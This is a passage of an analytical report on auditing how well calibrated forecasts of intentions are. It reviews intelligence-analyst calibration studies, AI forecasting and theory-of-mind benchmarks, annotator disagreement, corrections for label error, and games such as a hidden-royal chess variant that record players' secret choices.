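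Mandel and Barnes did test two of the other exclusions, forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and forecasts without numbers. Ambiguous outcomes arose mostly because the forecast was too imprecise and the evidence pointed both ways. The coders had marked many of these cases as partial occurrences or partial non-occurrences, and the rest as unknown. When Mandel and Barnes included them with outcome values of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 respectively, the Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090. In a separate test, they assigned 50% to the forecasts without numbers, which used words like "could" and "might", and the score was 0.097. They conclude that the good results don't come from selecting favourable cases.

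The first test, however, is too lenient because it scores ambiguous forecasts against intermediate labels. A forecast of 90% scored against a label of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.4² = 0.16. If the analysts had worded the claim precisely, the forecast would have scored 0.01 if the claim turned out true and 0.81 if false, which averages 0.41 if both are equally likely. Intermediate labels therefore lower the expected score of each ambiguous forecast by about 0.19 to 0.25. If we treat the coders' labels as fair probabilities and add this back, the Brier score for all the forecasts with numbers is about 0.13 or 0.14. That is almost double the published figure, but still much better than the roughly 0.24 the analysts would have got by always stating the base rate.

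The second test is also limited because a 50% forecast receives a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The test therefore penalises vague wording regardless of whether the events described as ones that "might" happen occurred.

Even the unambiguous labels contain some errors. The two coders agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both coded, which is roughly what we would expect if each mislabelled 5% at random. With labels like that, claims that were always true would seem to be true only 95% of the time, so an auditor couldn't use them to check whether claims a system gives a 99% probability are true 99% of the time.

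### Why other studies found overconfidence

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports nearly the opposite result. The participants were 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, attending courses at four defence colleges. Statements they considered 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They had some idea which statements were more likely to be true, but lost the benefit by choosing probabilities that were too extreme.

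Friedman also found a bias towards saying yes, which matters for any question of the form "does this state intend to attack?" Half of the participants might be asked whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. Just naming a possibility seems to make people think it is more likely.

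The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were much better calibrated. On average they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they considered most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. But events they called certain happened only 84% of the time. An hour of training helped. Moore and colleagues found that untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points, compared with 0.7 for trained people working in teams.

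Friedman summarises two smaller studies of US intelligence, both inconclusive. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts and found them poorly calibrated overall, with overconfidence in some areas and underconfidence in others. The reports seldom gave numbers, so other analysts had to infer the probabilities from the text. Those analysts had just given their own probabilities for the same questions, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.52, so some of the errors may come from their readings rather than from the original forecasts.

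Nicholas Miller examined 199 US judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons, made between 1957 and 1966. They were very overconfident at first but improved over time. This study comes closest to scoring intentions, because many of the judgements were about whether a government meant to build a bomb, and historians have had decades to find out. Whether a judgement counts as correct still depends on how historians classify each country. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* includes one analysis that substitutes another scholar's classifications and one that uses only assessments of outcomes. Both checks would be useful in an audit of intention forecasts.

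The larger studies differ in much more than their results:

| Study | Where the probabilities came from | Claims or questions scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel and Barnes | Canadian analysts' reviewed reports | 1,514 | Underconfident |
| Lehner and colleagues | Readers of ten published analyses | 144 | Slightly overconfident |
| Moore and colleagues | Volunteers, who could update their forecasts | 344 | Overconfident by 2 points |
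| Friedman | Officials' quick survey answers | More than 250 | Very overconfident |

The most obvious difference is how much work went into each estimate. The Canadian analysts consulted colleagues and had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions, and Friedman presents the results as a measure of their intuition, not of the judgements they make at work.

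The questions were also chosen differently. Analysts who write their own forecasts can concentrate on claims they have good evidence for, and very few of the Canadian forecasts were between 40% and 60%. The officials had to answer the survey's questions. In the tournament, IARPA left out the easy questions, but forecasters could skip questions, and the average forecaster answered 65 of the 344.

Harder questions alone probably don't account for the officials' overconfidence, because the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts. Most of Friedman's statements were about current facts, but that doesn't explain the overconfidence either, because the officials were even more overconfident about future events. Using words instead of numbers didn't help them, since 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. I wouldn't rule out a difference in skill between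 officials and analysts, but none of these studies gave both groups the same questions.

AI systems differ in the same ways. A model that answers in one step is like Friedman's officials, while a system that gathers evidence, drafts a forecast and revises it works more like the Canadian division. A calibration score for one is weak evidence about the other's calibration, even if both use the same underlying model. The auditor should test the whole system on questions like those its users ask.

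### AI forecasters in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on tournament questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. People and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) showed a bot leading it on 20 August. AI systems later took the top two places, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026).

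The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a similar result on another benchmark. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional forecasting record. But the comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

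It is unclear how far these results apply to intentions, because neither Metaculus nor the Forecasting Research Institute scores questions about decisions separately. Metaculus gives two typical questions from its spring 2026 tournament: how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Tesla's deliveries depend mostly on factories and customers, while the OpenAI filing depends directly on a decision by the company's leaders. Metaculus breaks down the scores by answer format. The Forecasting Research Institute separates questions generated from data series from those taken from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events. One AI system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, but those questions mix decisions with other events.

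Sorting the questions by hand would be easy, but there may be too few of them. In the spring tournament, professionals and bots had 99 questions in common, and the margin of error on the difference between the teams' scores was about 3.6 points either way. If a third of those questions concerned decisions, and scores on them varied as much as they did overall, the margin for that third would be about 6.3 points, so only a large difference would be detectable.

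Votes are a convenient source of more such questions. *UNBench*, which *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites, tests whether models can predict votes in the UN Security Council. Each vote is a deliberate act by a government, with a date and a public record. It is a good label for a forecast of how the government intends to vote, particularly a forecast made just before the meeting, though it doesn't reveal the government's reasons. Old votes are less useful for testing a model that may have been trained on accounts of them. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* avoids this problem by using a conflict that began after the models' training ended.

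Tournament scores also combine calibration with discrimination, so an audit needs to measure calibration separately. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, measured it for five models from late 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. Nel used 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that closed after the models' training data ended. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2.

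The figure of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 is probably too high because the model often gave a different probability from the one requested. Nel asked each model to answer yes or no, and then to give the probability of yes. GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% only once. But it answered 65% of the questions correctly when the right answer was yes for only 40% of them, so it must often have answered no while giving a number above 50%. In those cases the number was presumably its confidence in "no", but the scoring treated it as confidence in "yes". If its average stated confidence of 80% was confidence in its own answers, the model was overconfident by about 15 points, which is still a lot but far less than 0.395 suggests.

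Claude Opus 4.5 may forecast people's decisions less accurately than other events, judging by Nel's results by category. Kalshi's "mentions" questions typically ask whether a particular person will use a particular word in public, which is largely up to the speaker. The model got 10 of these 19 questions right, and its Brier score on them was 0.357, compared with 0.227 overall. But it was right on 69% of all the questions, and a model with that accuracy would get 10 or fewer out of 19 right about one time in ten by chance.

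### How many forecasts an audit needs

Suppose a system claims 90% and the auditor suspects that the true rate is 80%. The auditor wants at most a 5% risk of accusing a well-calibrated system, and an 80% chance of catching one that is miscalibrated by this much. If p is the stated probability and q the true rate, the number of independent forecasts needed is approximately

n = [(1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]².

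With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the numerator is 1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4 = 0.924. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 85 forecasts, all of which must assign a probability of 90%.

Checking calibration on rare events takes far more forecasts. An auditor needs about 980 to detect that events given a 1% chance happen 2% of the time. About 20 of the events should then occur, instead of 10. Mandel and Barnes's division produced roughly 220 scored forecasts a year on all subjects, so even if all of them had been 1% forecasts of war, collecting 980 would have taken more than four years. The difference between 1% and 2% matters a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on defence, or to a company deciding which of its millions of users to investigate.

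The forecasts also have to be independent, and forecasts about intentions often aren't. If a system makes five forecasts about the same crisis, a single change of mind by one leader could make all five wrong. If each crisis has m forecasts and the correlation between their outcomes is r, the auditor needs about 1 + (m − 1)r times as many forecasts. With five forecasts per crisis and a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs three times the original 85, or 255 forecasts from 51 crises.

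Large datasets can contain less evidence than they seem to. The Good Judgment Project collected 494,552 forecasts on only 344 questions. The officials Friedman studied made 63,130 assessments of a little over 250 statements. Asking more people, or running the same model a thousand more times, provides more information about the forecasters but adds no new outcomes.

An auditor can increase the sample by combining forecasts of war with forecasts of more frequent events, such as votes and troop movements, but the combined score will mostly reflect the frequent events. A system that is well calibrated on thousands of votes could therefore score well even if it is badly calibrated on the few decisions its users care about most.

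### Whether agencies keep score

Samples of this size are possible only if an organisation records its forecasts when it makes them and later records what happened. The US *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203) partly support this practice. Under them, analysts should be as accurate as possible and state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clearly enough for others to check. The standards also note that nobody can check accuracy later without the necessary information, but they don't prescribe a way of scoring it.

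*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) states that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy. Lehner and colleagues list the objections they heard from analysts. Some said the truth often remains unknown even in hindsight, or that a forecast may lead policymakers to prevent the event. Others thought keeping score would distract from the real purpose of analysis, which is to help policymakers understand a situation.

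These are reasonable objections to judging an analyst on a single forecast. Lehner and colleagues reply that systematic scoring is all the more necessary because analysts can remember their forecasts too kindly when individual cases are hard to judge. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that political experts misremembered their own probabilities as 10 to 15 points closer to what had happened. Lehner and colleagues expected intelligence analysts to overestimate their accuracy too, but the forecasts they scored were reasonably good. Of the 34 events that readers took to be 80% likely, 28 (82%) happened.

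Mandel and Irwin found that Canadian forecasts were accurate whether or not the analysts had attached numbers to them, but that accuracy suffers substantially when readers rely on their own interpretation of terms such as "likely". The Canadian division left its numbers out of the finished reports, so its calibration error of 0.016 applies to probabilities that the policymakers reading those reports never saw.

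## Labels supplied by people: stories, annotators and self-reports

An auditor who doesn't want to wait for an event, or doesn't trust it as a proxy for the intention, can use a label from a person. A writer can decide what a fictional character believes, viewers of a video can judge what a pedestrian wants, and agents can report their own intentions. These labels are more direct evidence of intention than events such as an attack or a purchase, but people also get them wrong, sometimes in ways that make the system look better than it is.

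### Stories with a fixed answer

Psychologists have long tested children's theory of mind with stories about someone who believes something false. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts these tests for AI models. In one story, a boy called Leo tells his mother in a toy shop that he wants a red race car. While she queues, he changes his mind and shouts that he would rather have a blue robot, but the shop is noisy and she doesn't hear him. Asked what she thinks he wants, the reader should say the race car. Anyone who says the robot has confused what they know with what she knows. The shop has no race cars left, so she buys a robot and tells Leo that the toy he asked for had sold out. Explaining why he is surprised when he opens the bag is harder, because the reader has to work out what Leo thinks his mother heard.

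This label is more certain than any label for a real person, because Leo's mother has no beliefs except those the story's author gave her. The author still has to include the facts that the answer depends on. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) combined questions from nine benchmarks and dropped 50 of them because the stories left out a necessary event. Three of the researchers also answered 270 of the questions, and on average any two of them agreed on only 82%.

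Most benchmarks measure only accuracy. On the CoMMET stories that need no pictures, Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question correctly for 93% of the stories, compared with 76% for human participants. For stories mainly about intentions, the figures were 90% and 67%. These scores don't measure calibration, since a model that is right 93% of the time might assign its answers an average probability of 99% or 80%.

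A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had two small models predict whether readers of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment. The larger model was right more often (53.6% against 49.1%), but its expected calibration error was higher (0.200 against 0.165). A formula that used only each reader's past share of likes had higher accuracy and lower calibration error than either model.

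Chung and colleagues tested Jev, a model that chooses between fixed options and gives each a probability, and examined the answers to which it gave at least 90%. On the ToMATO benchmark, which asks about the private thoughts of language models playing characters, 1.8% of these answers were wrong. On SimpleToM, which also covers how characters will behave given what they know, 34.9% were wrong, so Jev was overconfident by at least 25 percentage points. About 47% of its answers on each benchmark reached the 90% mark, so a user couldn't have guessed the difference from how often Jev was confident. Pooling the two benchmarks gives an error rate of about 15%, which is far from the rate on either one. On a third benchmark, Hi-ToM, Jev made no errors at this level of confidence, but only 33 answers reached it.

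An auditor would learn little about forecasts of real people even from a good result of this kind. A careful reader of Leo's story should be almost certain of the answer, so a system that gives it 70% is unsure of its own reading. But even a careful observer ought to be unsure about the woman at the kerb. Story benchmarks test uncertainty about how to read a story far more than uncertainty that remains after careful observation. The people who write the stories also choose how often characters are mistaken or ignorant. In the SimpleToM stories that Chung and colleagues used for one experiment, the right answer to whether a character was aware of something was always no. A system that ignored the stories and always answered "no" with 99% confidence would look almost perfectly calibrated.

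A small change to a story can also reverse the right answer. If the toy shop is quiet, Leo's mother hears him, but a model that has learned the usual pattern may still answer "race car". *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) warns that models may have been trained on many similar tests and may rely on the structure of the story instead of the characters' mental states. Chung and colleagues cite 2023 work by Tomer Ullman in which small alterations exposed failures that good average scores had hidden.

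In their own experiment, the researchers attached a reason to each possible answer in 249 questions that Jev had previously answered correctly. When they swapped the reasons for the right answer and a wrong one, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 25.3%. Neutral filler text had no such effect. The story, question and answers stayed the same, so a calibration score from questions without reasons may not hold for a chatbot whose users offer them.

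Other benchmarks from 2026 make it harder to succeed by recognising a pattern. CoMMET reveals its stories in stages and has models answer in their own words. *DialToM* (2026) tests whether models can use mental states as well as name them. Most of its 14 models identified the speakers' mental states at least 80% of the time, but scored near or below chance (25%) when they had to use those states to predict how a conversation would continue. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a consistency test. If a model infers a mental state from an action, it should also predict that action from that mental state. Rocca and colleagues test models through live play instead of stories. These are better tests of understanding, but CoMMET and DialToM still score only whether the answers are right.

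### What viewers think a person intends

Intention labels for real people have to come from a different source. For the Pedestrian Intention Estimation dataset (PIE), viewers watched short clips filmed from a car and said whether a pedestrian wanted to cross the street. According to *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024), the clips ended when the pedestrian started to cross or, for those who never crossed, when they were last visible. The intention label combines the viewers' votes, and a separate label records whether the pedestrian crossed in front of the car. A pedestrian who wants to cross but lets the car go first can therefore be labeled as intending to cross but not crossing.

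The paper cautions that the intention labels are "not ground truth per se", although the dataset looks like what an auditor of driverless cars needs. The labels record what viewers thought. The viewers also judged whether pedestrians "intended (or wanted)" to cross, which blurs Bratman's distinction between intending and wanting. *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) describes an extended version in which 1,410 pedestrians are labelled as intending to cross and 432 are not. Five people watched the videos to check these labels and the reasons given for them, and largely approved. They were observers too, so their approval shows only that other people who see the same video find the labels plausible.

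Viewers often disagree, and the usual remedy is to take the majority vote as the answer. Suppose ten viewers judge each of 100 pedestrians, and each time seven say the pedestrian wants to cross and three say otherwise. A system that gives each pedestrian a 70% chance of wanting to cross matches the viewers exactly. But the majority vote labels all 100 as wanting to cross, so the system looks underconfident by 30 percentage points. To look calibrated against these labels, it would have to predict 100% for every pedestrian, even though three in ten viewers disagreed.

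*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem on about 1,500 pairs of sentences, chosen because earlier judges had disagreed about them. A hundred people had judged how the sentences in each pair were related, for example whether one followed from the other. A classifier that reproduced the share of votes for every answer had an expected calibration error of 0.25 against the majority label. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, scored 0.14, which is better by this measure.

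Baan and colleagues propose comparing the forecast with the whole spread of votes. Their strictest measure is

DistCE(x) = ½ × Σ |f(c) − v(c)|,

where f(c) is the probability that the system gives to answer c for case x, v(c) is the share of people who chose it, and the sum runs over all the answers. For a yes-or-no question, this is just the gap between the stated probability and the share of yes votes. The choice of measure matters. A standard correction that makes a model's probabilities less extreme cut RoBERTa's expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. By the usual measure the correction had nearly solved the problem, while the model's probabilities were still far from the votes on individual cases.

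The method needs many votes. If 70% of all possible viewers would say yes, a system that predicts 70% will typically differ from the share among nine viewers by about 12 points. The gap falls to about 7 points with 24 viewers and 4 points with 100. *PSI* (2021), another pedestrian dataset, has between 9 and 24 annotators per video, who reassess the pedestrian's intention frame by frame. That is enough to show which cases divide people, but even a perfect forecaster would typically show gaps of about 7 to 12 points in cases like the 70% example.

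A more serious objection is that matching the votes measures agreement with observers, not accuracy about the intention of the person they are observing. If the woman at the kerb has decided to cross, the three viewers who say otherwise are wrong, whereas how two sentences are related may depend on little more than how people understand them.

The vote share isn't the best estimate one can make from the votes. Suppose that each viewer is right 70% of the time and that half of all pedestrians want to cross. If the viewers make their mistakes independently, a seven-to-three vote gives odds of (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, that the pedestrian wants to cross, which is a probability of 97%. In that case the majority label is nearly always right, and a system that predicts 70% is underconfident. If instead all the viewers respond to the same misleading cues, their combined vote may be no more informative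 than one viewer's, and 70% is about right. An auditor can't tell from the votes alone how much the viewers' mistakes overlap, so they have to find out what some of the pedestrians intended.

### Learning it from the agent

Researchers can know a person's intention by assigning it. In *That was not what I was aiming at!*, Surendran and Wagner (2022) had ten people throw a ball at a grid of nine zones, and an experimenter called out the zone to aim for before each throw. Of 1,227 throws, 582 (47%) missed the intended zone, including 192 that missed the grid altogether. An auditor who assumed that people aimed for the zone they hit would therefore mislabel nearly half of the throws. Surendran and Wagner point out that most earlier studies discarded the misses, which guarantees that intention and outcome agree.

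Two people then watched videos of 50 throws and tried to name the intended zone. On average they were right 33% of the time when the camera faced the thrower, 25% from the side and 16% from an angle in between, compared with 11% for random guessing. They couldn't see the ball land, and seeing whether someone wants to cross a road is probably easier than seeing which of nine small squares they are aiming at. PIE's labels may therefore be much more accurate than these judgments, but PIE contains no record of the pedestrians' own intentions to check them against.

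Outside a laboratory, someone usually has to ask the agent what it intends. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) collected such reports during twelve games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make alliances and betray them. Players had to mark each message as truthful or as a lie before the chat program would deliver it. They marked about 5% of the 17,289 messages as lies. A strength of this design is that senders recorded their intentions before they could know whether a lie would work, so hindsight couldn't bias their answers.

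Players had to choose between the two labels, and a long message that mixed truth with lies counted as a lie. A lie about why a player was slow to reply therefore got the same label as a lie about where an army was going. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorted the lies by type and found that deceptive moves, the kind most relevant to what a player will do next, made up less than 1.7% of all messages. A system that predicted these labels perfectly would detect every labeled lie, but its output would often not show what the player planned to do instead.

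A player can also make a promise sincerely and break it later. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) gives the example of a player who breaks a promise and then claims to have typed the order wrong. This excuse is a lie about a past intention, and an auditor who asked for explanations after the game might well be given the same excuse.

The Diplomacy players had little reason to mislead the researchers, since their opponents didn't see the marks. A player could have marked true messages as lies to win a $10 prize for the most lies that others believed, but Peskov and colleagues kept the prize small, monitored the games and found no abuse. A government planning an attack or a chatbot user planning a poisoning has strong reasons to mislead, so self-reports are least reliable for the intentions that auditors most need to check.

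Honest people may also be unsure of their own minds, and a yes-or-no label doesn't record this. *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024) uses a set of video conversations between strangers who afterwards rated, in private and on a seven-point scale, how much they liked each other and how much they thought the other person liked them. Each person's guess can therefore be compared with the other person's own rating. Across this and two other sets of conversations, language models could explain only about 7% of the variation in people's uncertainty.

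Sicilia and Alikhani convert each rating into a probability, which they treat as the person's certainty that they like their partner more than would happen by chance. This step is questionable, because someone who circles 4 out of 7 may be completely certain that they like their partner moderately. In one of the other datasets, outside annotators rated how satisfied the users were, so those labels have the same weakness as PIE's. An audit of intentions would do better to ask people directly how likely they think they are to do something.

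Sensors can provide evidence of people's intentions without asking them. In *HumanCOIN*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 12,500 hours of first-person video of people doing tasks with their hands. The dataset includes estimates of where the wearers were looking, plus electrical signals from the forearm muscles for 2,500 of the hours and from the scalp for 500 of those. When someone lifts a cup, they look at the rim before moving their hand, and their muscles tense for the expected weight before the cup leaves the table.

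These signals come before the action and don't depend on what people are willing to admit. But Wu and colleagues call them proxies and don't claim that they identify the intention. A person may look at a cup because they mean to lift it or because they are trying not to knock it over. For most of the hours of video, another program inferred the gaze from the footage, so an auditor who used it as a label would partly be comparing one model's output with another's. The signals also concern the next movement of a hand, and they have no obvious equivalent for a decision that a government cabinet will carry out in six months.

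### When people don't do what they said

Testing self-reports against what people do next would wrongly discredit many honest people, because Sheeran found that about 47% of those who intend to act don't. Intentions do predict behaviour to some extent. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports that an earlier review of 422 studies by Sheeran found a correlation of 0.53 between the two, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour.

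In the studies behind the 47% figure, which covered exercise, condom use and cancer screening, only 7% of people who didn't intend to act did so. For actions like these, acting is therefore good evidence that a person intended to, but not acting is only weak evidence that they didn't.

Correlations between intentions and behaviour might exaggerate how much intentions matter, since people may intend to do what they already do. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore looked at 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions. On average, a medium-to-large change in intentions changed behaviour by only 0.36 standard deviations.

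People often fail to act on a stated intention because they forget. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot what they had intended to do after a five-second delay, and 24% did so when their attention was divided. They also conclude that an intention's stability over time is the best sign that someone will act on it, and *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (2022) likewise links strong intentions with both stability and better prediction of behaviour. An auditor will learn more by asking people twice, some weeks apart, than by asking them once how sure they are. Someone whose answer changes may have been telling the truth the first time, so auditors should score a forecast against the report closest to the date the forecast refers to.

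### Correcting for wrong labels

All of these labels contain errors, and even random errors distort a calibration score. Suppose the claims a system makes with 95% confidence are true 95% of the time, but 10% of the labels are wrong at random. Of every 100 such claims, about 85.5 are true and labeled true, and about 0.5 are false but labeled true. The system therefore appears to be right only 86% of the time.

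In general, if a share q of the claims is true and a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the observed share r is

r = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e.

Random errors pull every group of claims towards 50%, so a perfectly calibrated system looks overconfident at both ends of the scale:

| Share of claims that are true | Observed if 5% of labels are wrong | Observed if 10% are wrong | Observed if 20% are wrong |
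|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% | 89.2% | 79.4% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% |
| 70% | 68% | 66% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 14% | 23% |

An auditor who knows the error rate can reverse the calculation:

q = (r − e) / (1 − 2e).

With r = 0.86 and e = 0.1, this gives 0.76/0.8 = 0.95, as it should. But dividing by 0.8 makes the margin of error a quarter wider. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the margin becomes five times as wide.

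The two kinds of mistake needn't be equally common. If a share m of the true claims is labelled "false" and a share w of the false claims is labelled "true", the formula becomes q = (r − w) / (1 − m − w). Suppose an auditor uses behaviour as the label for intention and, as in Sheeran's figures, 47% of those who intend to act don't and 7% of the others do. If the claims about intentions that a system makes with 90% confidence are true 90% of the time, they will seem to be true only 48% of the time (0.9 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.484). The correction recovers the 90%, since (0.484 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.47 − 0.07) = 0.9.

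Small mistakes about the labels' error rates can change an audit's result. An observed 86% accuracy fits both a system that is right 95% of the time with 10% of labels wrong and one that is right 90% of the time with 5% wrong. An auditor who assumed 10% when the truth was 5% would therefore clear an overconfident system that claimed 95% confidence but was right only 90% of the time. To measure the error rate, the auditor needs more reliable labels for a random sample of cases, such as the pedestrians' own answers. Agreement among annotators is not enough, because they may all make the same mistake.

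The correction also fails when the label errors tend to agree with the system's predictions. Suppose developers train a system on viewers' votes, and viewers often mistake people waiting for a bus for people about to cross. The system learns the same mistake. It assigns a 95% probability of wanting to cross to each of 100 pedestrians, of whom 80 want to cross and 20 are waiting for a bus. Viewers label the 80 correctly but label 15 of the other 20 as wanting to cross. The system appears perfectly calibrated because 95 of the 100 pedestrians are labelled as wanting to cross, although only 80 do.

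That result wouldn't prompt an auditor to look for a problem, and a correction that assumes random errors would make it more misleading. If 3% of labels are wrong across the whole dataset, the formula gives (0.95 − 0.03)/0.94, or about 98%, and the system looks slightly underconfident. If the auditor somehow learned that 15% of the labels in this group were wrong, the formula would give 114%, a sign that the errors aren't random.

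Using AI models to produce or check labels creates a similar risk. For CoMMET, Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the stories and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the models tested. Chen and colleagues had three experts check the stories, and found that the judge agreed closely with human experts. Flash-Lite also scored below GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, so there is no sign of a large bias. But a model could still get credit for some of the misreadings it shares with related models.

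To detect such errors, an auditor has to check labels on the system's most confident claims against a source that doesn't share the system's mistakes. In the bus-stop example, asking the 100 pedestrians would show that viewers had wrongly labelled three quarters of those who didn't want to cross and none of those who did. With m = 0 and w = 0.75, the formula gives (0.95 − 0.75)/0.25, which is the correct 80%. But the auditor would then have the pedestrians' own answers and no longer need the viewers' labels for that group.

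## Games in which the hidden intention is recorded

In a computer game, the software can record a player's secret choice as the player makes it. This gives an auditor a label that doesn't depend on viewers' opinions or the player's admissions, unlike the marks Diplomacy players put on their own lies. The auditor can also ask for a forecast before every move and compare it with the move the forecaster then makes.

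Depending on the game, the software may record a choice that the player can still revise, a role that fixes what the player wants, or only the probability that a program will make a particular move. A revisable choice is the closest of these to an intention in Bratman's sense, because the player has settled on it and plans around it.

### Chess with a hidden royal piece

In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had language models play a chess variant in which the king isn't always the piece to capture. From the fourth turn, a player can secretly make any other piece royal instead, and can do so again 15 moves later. Whoever captures the opponent's royal piece wins. On each turn, the model chose a move and listed the squares where the opponent's royal piece might be, with a probability for each. The software logged every secret change, so Joshi could score each probability against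 the truth.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, played 80 games in two batches. It captured 62 pieces to which it had assigned at least a 50% probability of being royal, and only one of them was (none of 22 in the first batch and one of 40 in the second). The Brier score for its captures was 0.1445. It would have scored 0.0203 by assigning the same probability to each of the opponent's remaining pieces.

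Part of the explanation is that captured pieces are rarely royal. Players capture what their opponents leave exposed, and capturing a royal piece ends the game, so it can happen at most once per game. If the opponent has 12 pieces left, the uniform guess gives each piece about an 8% chance of being royal, and its score of 0.0203 implies that only about 1.6% of the captured pieces were royal. That share stays below 2% for any number of pieces between 8 and 16.

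This explains why so few captures were correct, but not why the model was so confident. The exposed pieces were visible to the model, and a well-calibrated player would have given them low probabilities of being royal. The pieces that Flash-Lite rated as likely to be royal were royal about as rarely as captured pieces in general, so its confidence seems to have carried no information.

Flash-Lite may just be overconfident about everything. Joshi cites a benchmark on which it was the worst calibrated of 15 models, but argues that general overconfidence would be spread evenly. Instead, 99.3% of the gap between the model's Brier score and that of a uniform guess came from high-confidence captures. This argument is weak, because any overconfident forecaster will get most of its squared error from its most confident claims. A false claim made at 70% adds 0.49 to the total, while one made at 10%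 adds 0.01.

Scoring every turn, not only captures, avoids the problem that captured pieces are unusual. Joshi scored every square that Flash-Lite named from the point at which the royal piece could have changed. The model's Brier score was worse than that of a uniform guess by 0.059 in one batch and 0.070 in the other. Later in the game the gap was between 0.098 and 0.112, slightly below the 0.124 for captures. An earlier analysis found no gap because it included the opening, when the king is still royal by rule. The model scored well there just by knowing the rules, which hid its later errors.

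The opponent was a fixed chess program that took no account of what the model believed, and it moved its royal status at nearly random times. No method Joshi tried reliably beat the uniform guess, not even a tracker with access to the game's internal state. Because there was almost nothing to infer, the study provides little evidence about how well models infer intentions. It is still a fair test of calibration, because a forecaster that can't tell the pieces apart can spread its probabilities evenly.

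Only Flash-Lite went through the full set of tests. For the other models, Joshi reports just the captures made with high confidence:

| Model | High-confidence captures | Royal pieces among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, allowed four times as much output | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 | 50% |

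Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been only slightly overconfident, or not at all, if most of its probabilities were just above 50%. But with eight captures, its true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Only the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be easily explained by chance.

The game's result can hide all of this. In one game, Flash-Lite put 70% on one square and 20% on another, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece happened to be royal, so the model won, and an auditor who looked only at wins would have counted this as a success.

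Missing answers can also distort the scores. Flash-Lite gave a usable move and forecast on 86% of its first 25 turns in a game but on only 48% of the next 25, so scores for the middle of the game leave out about half the turns. If most of a model's missing answers are in confusing positions, the remaining forecasts will make it look better than it is.

### Hide-and-seek against programs with known beliefs

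Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used a much simpler game, in which there was something to infer. In each round, two players choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if they choose the same place and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. The language model played against programs, some of which learned from its past choices to predict its next one. For each round, the researchers knew what such a program predicted and how likely it was to choose each place.

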